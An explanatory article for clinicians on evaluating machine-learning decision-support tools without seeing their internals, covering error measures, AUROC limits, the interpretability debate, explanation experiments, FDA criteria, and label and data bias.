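# How clinicians can judge machine-learning recommendations without seeing inside the model

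## What the clinician sees and how the tool behind it was made

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Doctors had decision rules long before they had such software. They use the Ottawa ankle rules, for example, to decide from a few findings whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, and anyone can learn these rules. Many newer tools contain a machine-learning model, which a computer has fitted to the records of past patients. The model turns a new patient's data into a score, category or text. The clinician who receives this result usually cannot inspect the model.

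Such tools are now common. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US physicians used AI in their practice for at least one of 17 listed purposes. The most common purpose, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. Another 28% used it to write up billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis; physicians could name more than one purpose. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of the physicians in a survey by the company Doximity said they used AI daily. Both surveys relied on self-reports. In *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), the publisher Elsevier's survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, 49% used AI for work, but only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, according to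 Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*.

### Four kinds of output

A risk score is a number, usually a percentage, that expresses how likely it is that an event will happen or has already happened unnoticed. For example, a patient about to go home might have a 30% risk of returning to hospital within a month. ASTP, the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals used predictive models inside their electronic records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 92% used them to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their health.

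An alert is a message that appears when a score passes a set value. A typical target is sepsis, an extreme and sometimes fatal reaction to infection. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) gives sepsis prediction as an example of how hospitals use these models. The nurse or doctor may never see the score, only a warning on the patient's chart.

An image finding is a category attached to a picture. For example, software can examine a photograph of the retina taken in a primary-care clinic and report whether it shows diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Such software suits health systems with many diabetic patients and few eye specialists. *How to Read Articles That Use Machine Learning*, a 2019 guide for doctors by Liu, Chen and two other Google Health researchers, uses it as the main example.

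Written advice comes from a large language model, which is trained on text and produces written answers. The most widely used American example is OpenEvidence, which answers a clinician's question with a summary of published research and links to the studies. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* describes a physician who used it to find out whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medicine. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The company supplied the data for that study and employs three of its co-authors, as TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi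 di OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence left the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, so clinicians in Europe are less likely to encounter it.

### From past records to an alert

In an invented example, four hospitals in one city hire a developer to build a score that warns of sepsis some hours before it becomes obvious. The developer starts with the electronic records of 50,000 adult admissions from 2019 to 2023. Someone has to choose which hospitals, years and patients to include. A doctor who treats short-stay or transplant patients has reason to ask whether the records include enough of them, because the developer may have dropped everyone who stayed less than a day, and the four hospitals may have no transplant ward.

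Next the developer needs an outcome label, the recorded event that the model will predict. The records don't establish beyond dispute who had sepsis. A billing code is easy to obtain and covers all 50,000 admissions, but hospital staff assign it after discharge, for payment. A panel of doctors could read the charts instead, but this would be slow and they would sometimes disagree. The developer chooses the billing code, so the model predicts the code, and the clinician can ask how closely the code matches the disease.

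The label also matters in testing, because it determines what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues describe a model for retinal photographs whose error (one minus AUROC, a measure explained below) was 6.6% when the correct answer was the majority vote of three specialists. The same model's error was 4.6% when the correct answer came from three specialists resolving their disagreements by adjudication, so nearly a third of the apparent error was due to how the correct answer had been set.

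The developer now sets 10,000 admissions aside and fits a model to the other 40,000. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, an old and simple method, with three inputs. It calculates a score, s, which starts at −5.0. A heart rate above 110 adds 1.5, a temperature above 38.3 °C adds 1.0, and a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L adds 2.3. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s into a risk. For a patient with a fast heart rate and raised lactate but no fever, s is −5.0 + 1.5 + 2.3 = −1.2, and the risk is 23%.

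Fitting means adjusting the four numbers until the predicted risks match the labels in the past records as closely as possible. Before fitting, the developer chooses settings such as how strongly to limit large weights. Developers usually try several settings and compare the results on a tuning set, here 8,000 of the 40,000 admissions.

At this stage, a clinician has reason to question the list of inputs. If the developer had included "a doctor has ordered antibiotics", the score would jump after someone had already suspected an infection. The score would look impressive in testing but give that doctor little useful information.

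The developer now tests the model on the 10,000 admissions set aside. A flexible model can match its training records perfectly and still do no better than chance on new patients, so results on the training records are poor evidence of how well it works. Liu and colleagues advise readers of a published study to look for a separate tuning set or an equivalent procedure. If the study describes neither, the developer may have adjusted the model on the test patients, and the results may be too good. The clinician can also ask where the test patients came from. Here they came from the same four hospitals as all the others, which makes the test easy.

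A risk of 23% triggers an alert only if it reaches the threshold, the score at which the hospitals have set the tool to raise one. After comparing several thresholds on the tuning set, they choose 20%. A lower threshold would catch more sepsis but also interrupt staff with more false alarms. The right balance depends on the harm of a missed case and on how busy the ward is, and clinicians can judge both at least as well as the developer. Developers sometimes enrich their data so that half of the patients have the disease. Liu and colleagues warn that a model built on such data may produce false positives if it is used unchanged on a general population, where few people have the disease.

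Once the tool is live, a high lactate result comes back for a patient with a fast pulse. The score rises from 3% to 23%, and a message on the nurse's screen suggests blood cultures and antibiotics. Somebody chose who would see that message, what it would recommend and how often the tool would recalculate the score. Somebody also chose to count a missing lactate result as normal, which is why the score stayed at 3% until the result arrived. A member of staff had ordered the lactate test, perhaps because they already suspected sepsis, so it is reasonable to ask the hospital whether the alert comes early enough to change anything.

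An image finding goes through the same steps. For the main retinal model in the guide by Liu and colleagues, 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees labeled 128,175 photographs, each of which was graded three to seven times. Written advice fits these steps less well because a free-text answer has no single label to match and no threshold to cross.

### Counting the errors

With the threshold at 20%, every one of the 10,000 test admissions falls into one of four groups.

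| | Sepsis label | No sepsis label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 350 | 950 | 1,300 |
| No alert | 150 | 8,550 | 8,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the tool raises an alert, here 350 of 500, or 70%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it raises no alert, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. Both start from patients whose outcome is known, but a clinician at the bedside sees the alert without knowing the outcome. The useful figure then is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, here 350 of 1,300, or 27%. Almost three in four alerts are false, even though a test that is "70% sensitive and 90% specific" may sound good.

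Accuracy, the share of patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. The invented tool gets 8,900 of 10,000 patients right, or 89%. A tool that never raised an alert would get 95% right but miss every case.

These figures change with the threshold. At 10%, the tool would also raise alerts for patients with a fever and raised lactate but a normal pulse, whose risk is 15%. These alerts would add 50 true positives and 275 false positives in the test data. Sensitivity would rise to 80%, while specificity would fall to 87% and PPV to 25%.

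Each threshold gives a different sensitivity and specificity, so developers like to report a single number that covers all thresholds. They plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is called the AUROC, though many papers write AUC or C statistic. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The invented score has an AUROC of 0.88.

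### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks patients. A clinician cannot use it to work out how many alerts to expect or how many will be false, because it covers all possible thresholds and a hospital uses one. It also does not depend on how common the outcome is. If sepsis were half as common, but the distribution of scores stayed the same among patients with sepsis and among those without it, AUROC would still be 0.88 while PPV would fall.

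AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the predicted risks, only on their order. If a programming error halved every score, the patients would stay in the same order and AUROC would not change, but the patient at 23% would now show 12% and no alert would appear. Calibration, which is whether about 20% of patients given a 20% risk go on to have the predicted event, has to be checked separately.

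A high AUROC can also come from easy comparisons. In the invented data, about 6,650 of the 9,500 patients without sepsis have none of the three warning signs, and doctors needed no help with them. Among patients with at least one sign, AUROC is only 0.78. Doctors might hesitate over these patients, so the lower figure is closer to what the tool can contribute on the ward. AUROC also doesn't distinguish the harm of missing a septic patient from that of disturbing a nurse needlessly, so somebody has to weigh those harms separately.

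### Internals and outside facts

A model's internals are its fitted weights, which Liu and colleagues call parameters, and the computation that uses them. In the invented score, the internals are four numbers and a formula, and a doctor could calculate the score on paper if the developer published them, but vendors often don't. Publishing the internals of a network that analyzes retinal photographs would help a clinician much less. The network repeats similar multiplication and addition through many layers, with millions of weights, and no single weight has a clinical meaning that a reader could check.

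Many other facts about a tool can be learned without access to its weights, including its purpose, the patients and labels used to develop it, where and how it was tested, and its error rates. Every figure in the table above came from comparing alerts with labels, which anyone with both lists could have done. Clinicians do depend on someone to make that comparison and publish the results. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends disclosing some of these facts. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. According to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt, it recommends that such software or its labelling identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

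Medicine already divides knowledge in this way for other technology. McCoy, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models*, give the example of magnetic resonance imaging. A general clinician needs to know only a little about the physics of particle spin, but has to know when to order a scan, how to interpret it and when it may mislead. McCoy, Ng and colleagues expect clinicians to evaluate how developers validated models that nobody can explain.

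The one remaining difference is that the four weights let a doctor see that raised lactate contributed more than the fast pulse to this patient's 23%, which error rates over 10,000 admissions cannot show.

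## Whether judging a recommendation requires seeing inside the model

Philosophers, computer scientists and regulators disagree about whether a doctor needs to know how a model reached its result before acting on it. They disagree partly because people use the word "explainable" for two things. Some models are small enough for a person to read directly, and researchers call these interpretable. Others are too large to read, and developers sometimes add a second program that produces an explanation after the model's output.

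### The comparison with drugs

People who think doctors can judge a model's recommendation without seeing its weights point to the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They prescribe both drugs because of evidence about their effects on patients.

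Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers had reason to hope that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. In the trial that tested this, people who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group, and the investigators stopped it early.

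Clinical judgement is often opaque too. An experienced physician may decide that a frail patient will not tolerate the standard dose without being able to list the signs behind that decision. A hospital can run a model on 10,000 old cases and count its errors, but it cannot do this with the physician's judgement. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to read can harm patients. For example, an invented test set contains 500 admissions labelled as sepsis. If an opaque model caught 75% of them and a readable one caught 70% with the same number of false alarms, the readable model would miss 25 more cases.

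In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give a philosophical version of this argument. They accept that no person can follow the computation inside a black box algorithm, but argue that a physician may still have good reason to believe its results if there is independent evidence that it is reliable. They call this position computational reliabilism. They add that a reliable result doesn't settle what the physician should do. For example, a trustworthy estimate that a patient has a 60% chance of surviving an operation doesn't settle whether this patient would want it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. Their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, discusses this gap between justified belief and justified action.

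The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while the patients, equipment and recording habits that shape a model's inputs differ between hospitals. A good test result in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will perform in another than it would be for a drug. The argument also applies only to well-tested tools. Its defenders would restrict each tool to the exact task for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and would repeat the tests as clinical practice changes.

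### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models. She writes that adding explanations to opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her rule that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Under this rule, opaque models would rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

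Much of the disagreement is about how often readable models are less accurate. A score with three inputs, like the sepsis example, can be readable without losing accuracy. Rudin's opponents expect readable models to be less accurate in tasks such as reading retinal photographs, where the most powerful methods are also the least readable. Rudin disputes that readability generally reduces accuracy, and includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace opaque ones. Her rule would require the vendor to build a readable model for each product and compare its accuracy with the opaque model's.

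A model's readability also depends on how many inputs it has. A logistic regression with three inputs is easy to follow, but one with 400 is not, although both use the same formula.

Some philosophers add that we should compare the decisions clinicians make with each model's help, rather than the models' accuracy, because those decisions are what patients receive. If clinicians understood a weaker model well enough to ignore its mistakes, their patients could do better than those whose clinicians followed a stronger model blindly. This is plausible, but it assumes that clinicians who can see a model's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad.

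### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known example in favour of readable models comes from Caruana and colleagues, who in 2015 described models for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The most accurate was an opaque neural network. In the records used to fit the models, patients with a history of asthma had died less often than others, so the models predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and typically sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate.

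The researchers found the flaw by reading a simpler model built from the same records. That model consisted of if-then rules, and one rule lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues preferred a model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem with asthma. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients with pneumonia have asthma, that all 1,000 go to intensive care, and that 50 of them die. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk is right on average. Its AUROC may be high, and its calibration looks good even among the patients with asthma alone. It would look just as good at another hospital if doctors there also sent these patients to intensive care. Now suppose that a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, and that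 20% of patients with asthma would die without intensive care. Deaths among the 1,000 would rise from 50 to 200.

Other checks from outside the model could have found the problem. Someone with access to the tool could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and seen that the predicted risk was lower with asthma. But they would have had to think of testing asthma or test every recorded condition. A clinician could also have asked what the outcome label meant, which was death under usual treatment. Anyone who knew how hospitals usually treated asthma might then have suspected that the label would mislead. A trial comparing care with and without the tool could have revealed the extra deaths, but only after patients had died.

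Defenders of opaque models argue instead that the mistake would be to use the model to decide who could do without intensive care, a task for which nobody had tested it. The model correctly predicted who would die given usual treatment, they point out, so a hospital could use it to look for patients who needed more than usual treatment. They are right that the score itself contained no error of arithmetic or prediction. But reading the rule was quick, put no patient at risk and did not depend on anyone suspecting asthma beforehand. Opening the model can reveal a flaw that nobody thought to test for, though there are other ways to discover one.

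Reading the model exposed the misleading asthma weight partly because doctors know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. They might have missed an equally misleading weight on an unfamiliar laboratory value. Being able to read a weight can also lead people to treat a statistical association as a cause and expect that changing the input will change the patient's outcome.

### What added explanations show

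When a model is too large to read, a vendor may offer an explanation of each output. For a risk score, this is usually a list of the inputs that raised or lowered the result. Two common methods for producing the list are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slight changes to the patient's data, records how the output changes, and fits a small, readable model to the results. SHAP takes the difference between this patient's prediction and an average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the output.

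Such explanations can be useful. If the pneumonia network had come with a list showing asthma as a factor that lowered risk, a doctor could have objected. If a heat map highlighted the corner of an X-ray, which contains only a hospital's printed label, a doctor would have reason to distrust the result.

A heat map shows which pixels influenced the model's output, but not what about them mattered. If the colour lies over the lower right lung, the model may have detected the white patch of a pneumonia, or a tube that doctors had already inserted. A clinician who expects pneumonia will probably assume the model detected pneumonia. The map can also highlight the right area even when the diagnosis is wrong.

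Durán and Jongsma raise a more basic difficulty. A second algorithm produces the explanation, and the clinician has no independent reason to believe that it represents the first one faithfully. The explanation may leave out important variables or group them misleadingly. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the explanation only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the second algorithm is itself transparent. Even when the list of variables is faithful, SHAP and LIME do not by themselves establish a biological mechanism or a causal relationship, as the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes.

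Rudin disagrees with Durán and Jongsma about what to do with an opaque model, but neither side thinks that adding an explanation makes it safe to trust. Rudin would replace the model, while Durán and Jongsma would look for evidence that it is reliable.

Explanation methods such as heat maps are more useful to developers than to clinicians. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues which found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. A developer can look for a pattern across thousands of heat maps and then alter the images to test a suspicion, while a clinician in the middle of a shift sees one map for one patient.

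### Experiments with clinicians

In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 231 saw only a model's predictions and 226 also saw explanations.

Each participant read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Participants judged the first two cases without a model, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. The next six cases included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague.

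*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a study that used predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Each prediction was explained with a heat map on the chest X-ray, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

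| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73% to about 62%, or 64% with a heat map. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heat maps seemed to have no effect on overreliance. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the maps to be obvious, colouring only areas unrelated to the disease. Without heat maps, most of the harm came from false-positive diagnoses.

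The experiment is strong evidence that a heat map doesn't reliably warn a clinician using a biased model for the first time. It is weaker evidence about daily practice, because the participants answered a web survey, were younger than average, and saw only six cases with a model. A doctor who used the same tool for months might notice that it suggested pneumonia in nearly every patient over 80. But the doctor would learn this from the tool's outputs and wouldn't need a heat map to do so.

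Later work gives only modest support for explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found a low risk of bias in only eight studies (15.7%). In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time without help and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a heat map raised accuracy to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. Since the heat map always came last, even that gain may partly reflect practice.

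Other studies in the review measured opinions. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust. An experiment with 118 people compared three kinds of explanation. Participants understood, trusted and liked explanations more when they showed how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. However, the participants were not experts, and higher trust is no benefit if it extends to wrong predictions.

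*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, reports a more hopeful result. Participants gave an answer, then saw the image again with the model's prediction, either alone or with an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. Explanations would be worth having if they made clinicians doubt bad advice and trust good advice in this way, but the standard errors were large, and the researchers say they need more participants to confirm the pattern.

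### The American legal test

In the United States, this dispute affects which software the government regulates as a medical device. A law of December 2016 excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, so software that reads retinal photographs does not qualify, however well its vendor explains it. Second, it must work with medical information, such as symptoms and test results. Third, it must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. Fourth, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

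In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on how it interprets the fourth condition. The guidance is not binding, and vendors may take another approach if clinicians can still review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA wants vendors to state the intended use and the inputs, explain the algorithm in plain language, and describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether they represent their own patients. It also wants vendors to report the results of validation studies and identify any groups of patients in whom performance varied widely or was not tested.

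Another recommendation is that the output should show which of the individual patient's input values are missing, corrupted or unexpected. The invented sepsis tool counted a missing lactate as normal and displayed a risk of 3%. Under this recommendation, the screen would also have shown the nurse that the lactate result was missing, which is more useful at that moment than the model's weights would be.

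Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, more likely. It therefore treats software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to oversee the same score as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

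Whether a clinician can review the basis of an opaque model's recommendation depends on what "basis" means. The FDA's recommendations do not include publishing the weights, and they allow for machine learning and proprietary software. A vendor can describe the data, tests, inputs and missing values of an opaque model as fully as those of a transparent one, so a clinician can review the basis if it consists of that information.

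One of the FDA's own examples suggests that the agency may want more. The software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, uses the patient's record and the written mammogram report to propose follow-up. Its labelling identifies its purpose, users and patients. The FDA says the software still fails the fourth condition because the vendor does not adequately disclose which information it uses. The vendor also gives no details of whether the development and validation data were independent, or of how cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. Nor are clinicians told which key variables influenced the recommendation.

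Better documentation would fix the first two faults. Fixing the third in an opaque model would require an added explanation, which would have the weaknesses that Durán and Jongsma describe. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues makes those weaknesses hard to dismiss. The FDA acknowledges that some developers may need to test with users whether their approach works. A list of key variables may formally satisfy the condition without enabling a doctor to recognise a bad recommendation.

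Software that fails the test is not banned, but it remains a device whose safety and effectiveness the FDA can examine. The law leaves part of the checking to the regulator, which makes sense when a clinician has too little time or information to do it. A doctor who receives sepsis alerts can reasonably ask the hospital whether the FDA has authorised the tool.

### What clinicians say they need

Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding*, interviewed 15 advanced medical students in Germany in the summer of 2021. The students discussed two imagined tools, one that guided a surgeon's cuts in the abdomen and one that predicted the course of chronic kidney disease and helped plan treatment. All the students wanted scientific proof that a tool was beneficial, but they disagreed about what else a doctor should know. The researchers distinguished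 two types of argument, which some students combined.

A "relying" clinician chooses whatever causes the least harm on average. Such a clinician wants to know a tool's risks and that a competent body has checked the evidence, but does not need to know how the tool works. One student said, "I'm not so incredibly interested in how this system comes to the benefit". If the tool was the best option on the evidence and the patient knew the risks, the doctor is not to blame for its occasional errors.

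A "controlling" clinician accepts the same evidence but feels obliged to check each recommendation against the particular patient. Checking requires some knowledge of machine learning, the data and its limits, and how the tool reached its conclusion. On this view, a clinician who follows a mistaken recommendation without checking it has failed the patient.

The relying view is close to the argument from tested drugs, and the controlling view gives a reason to want explanations. But checking helps only if the clinician can tell good outputs from bad ones. Suppose a tool is right in 88 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects 6 of its 12 errors but also overturns 10 correct answers will be right in only 84. One student suggested that the surgical system first mark the structures it has recognised and then propose a cut, which would make checking easier. A surgeon could compare the marks with the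 anatomy and see if the system had mistaken one structure for another, whereas a heat map is rarely as easy to verify.

These students had at least five months of full-time hospital work but had not used the tools they were discussing. Mingels and Penders (2026) studied people closer to practice, reanalysing 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about whether an output was relevant, how it fitted into their work and what they should do with it. What they needed to know varied with their role and setting, and some had developed a working knowledge of a tool by experimenting with it.

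Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that a vendor could meet a demand for technical openness and still leave a doctor without useful guidance. The clinicians Mingels and Penders studied largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a tool's uncertainty or errors.

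## What the tool was trained on, and where to find out

Whether a model's training patients and labels were suitable depends on what the tool is for, so it makes sense to ask about that first.

### What the tool is for

A good statement of purpose names the patients, the setting, the time span and the decision the output should inform. For the invented sepsis score, it might be "the risk of sepsis in the next six hours in adults on general wards, to help staff decide whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics; not for maternity or intensive care". A midwife can tell at once that this score is not for her patients. A vague statement such as "supports decisions in acute care" should worry her, because it rules nobody out and no test could show it to be false.

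How a prediction is used needs as much thought as the prediction itself. In a letter to the US health department, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could book someone else into the same slot. Clinics ended up double-booking poor and marginalised patients more often than others. Those patients may well have missed more appointments, as the model predicted, but those who came were more likely to have to share their slot. The clinics could have used the same prediction to choose which patients to phone the day before.

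It also helps to know how a tool's vendor is paid. A blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), describes a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The vendors' pay depends partly on the savings from denials. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A cautious tool that left doubtful cases to people would produce the same gap, so the figures don't prove that the payment scheme caused the refusals. But a doctor who knew about the scheme would have reason to look harder at a refusal.

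### Which patients were in the data

Even the 50,000 admissions behind the invented score may include too few patients of a particular kind to show how well it works for them. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 test admissions were transplant patients, and that 10 of those had sepsis. The tool could miss all 10 and still reach its overall sensitivity of 70% by catching 350 of the other 490 sepsis cases. Catching 7 of the 10 would be only weak reassurance, because with so few patients the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 93%.

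A transplant doctor needs to know how many transplant patients were in the data and how many of them had the outcome the tool predicts. A good description of the training data gives the same counts by age, sex, ethnicity and type of ward, and lists the hospitals, the years and the reasons for excluding patients. A large total described as "diverse" doesn't provide this information.

A tool that performs well overall can still perform badly for under-represented groups, and a single figure for all patients can hide this. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models that detect disease on chest X-rays, using five collections of images from around the world. Compared with radiologists, the models consistently underdiagnosed marginalised groups, and they did worst for patients in two of these groups, such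 as Black women.

Some hospitals respond to worries about racial bias by deleting race from the data. After California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022, several reported having removed race or patients' identities, but they did not report checking whether this had affected bias. An algorithm can be biased without using race, as was the best-known biased algorithm in American medicine. Deleting race leaves the label unchanged, along with inputs such as insurance and past use of care, which can differ between racial groups.

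### What the label was

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The help was meant for people with complex health needs, but the tool's training label was the cost of each patient's care. Cost must have seemed a sensible choice, since sicker patients usually cost more and billing records cover everyone.

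The American health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people each have four chronic illnesses. One sees several specialists and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can rarely get an appointment and costs $7,000. If a programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, a model that predicts costs perfectly will select only the first.

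Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the real tool. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified. The researchers estimated that the figure would have been 46.5% if the tool had treated equally sick patients equally.

They then fitted new models to the hospital's records and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The tool's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. By their measure, this reduced the bias by 84%.

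Counting chronic conditions only partly fixes the problem, because a person who never sees a doctor has no recorded conditions. Costs, referrals, prescriptions and hospital admissions also depend partly on whether someone got care. A clinician can test any label by asking whether two equally ill patients would always receive the same one. It is a good sign if the vendor has compared the label with what doctors found in the charts and can say how often the two differed. If the vendor says the tool predicts "need" or "deterioration" but cannot say which recorded event was used to represent it, that is a bad sign.

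Labels can also depend on treatment, as with the asthma patients whom intensive care had protected from dying of pneumonia.

### Who assigned it

Doctors, billing staff or software may have assigned the label. In a public collection of more than 112,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), software produced the labels by searching radiologists' reports for disease names. This is cheap, but it can miss diseases because radiologists write for colleagues who know the patient. If a report contains only "no change since yesterday", a colleague may know that the lung is still collapsed, but the software won't find the name of the disease.

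The vendor should be able to say how many people labelled the data, what training they had and how often they agreed. Percentage agreement can mislead when the disease is rare. Suppose two doctors agree on 90% of charts and each finds sepsis in 5% of them. Two people who each picked 5% of the charts at random would agree on about 90.5%. It is better to ask for a measure that allows for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

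A clinician should worry if the people who labelled the data could see the output of the tool or an earlier version of it. They may have followed that output when they were unsure, which would make the tool appear more accurate than it is.

### What was missing

Hospitals don't run every test on every patient. In the invented hospitals, doctors might order a lactate test for only 30% of patients, mostly those who already look ill. If the developer had dropped every admission without a lactate result, the model would have learned only from patients whose doctors were already concerned. This developer instead counted missing results as normal, which treats untested patients as if they had been tested and found healthy. Either choice can be defensible, but the vendor should be able to state how often each input was missing, how the developer handled the gaps and how well the tool works in patients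 who lack that input. Training only on complete records is worrying when few patients on the ward have them.

Outcomes can be missing too. A hospital that wants to predict readmission may know only about patients who return to it. Someone who is readmitted across town will be counted as not readmitted. If patients from one district often go elsewhere, the model will underestimate their risk.

### Shortcuts

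Even when doctors label the training data accurately, a model may learn a shortcut instead of how to recognise the disease. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Two older studies of chest X-rays are the standard examples.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model on images from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The model reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

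The researchers showed that a network could tell which source an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. X-rays contain plenty of clues to their source, such as the metal letters that technicians put beside a patient to mark left or right. These clues helped predict pneumonia because its rates at Mount Sinai and NIH were so different. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have achieved an AUROC of 0.861. That ranking would be useless to a doctor at Mount Sinai because it can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital.

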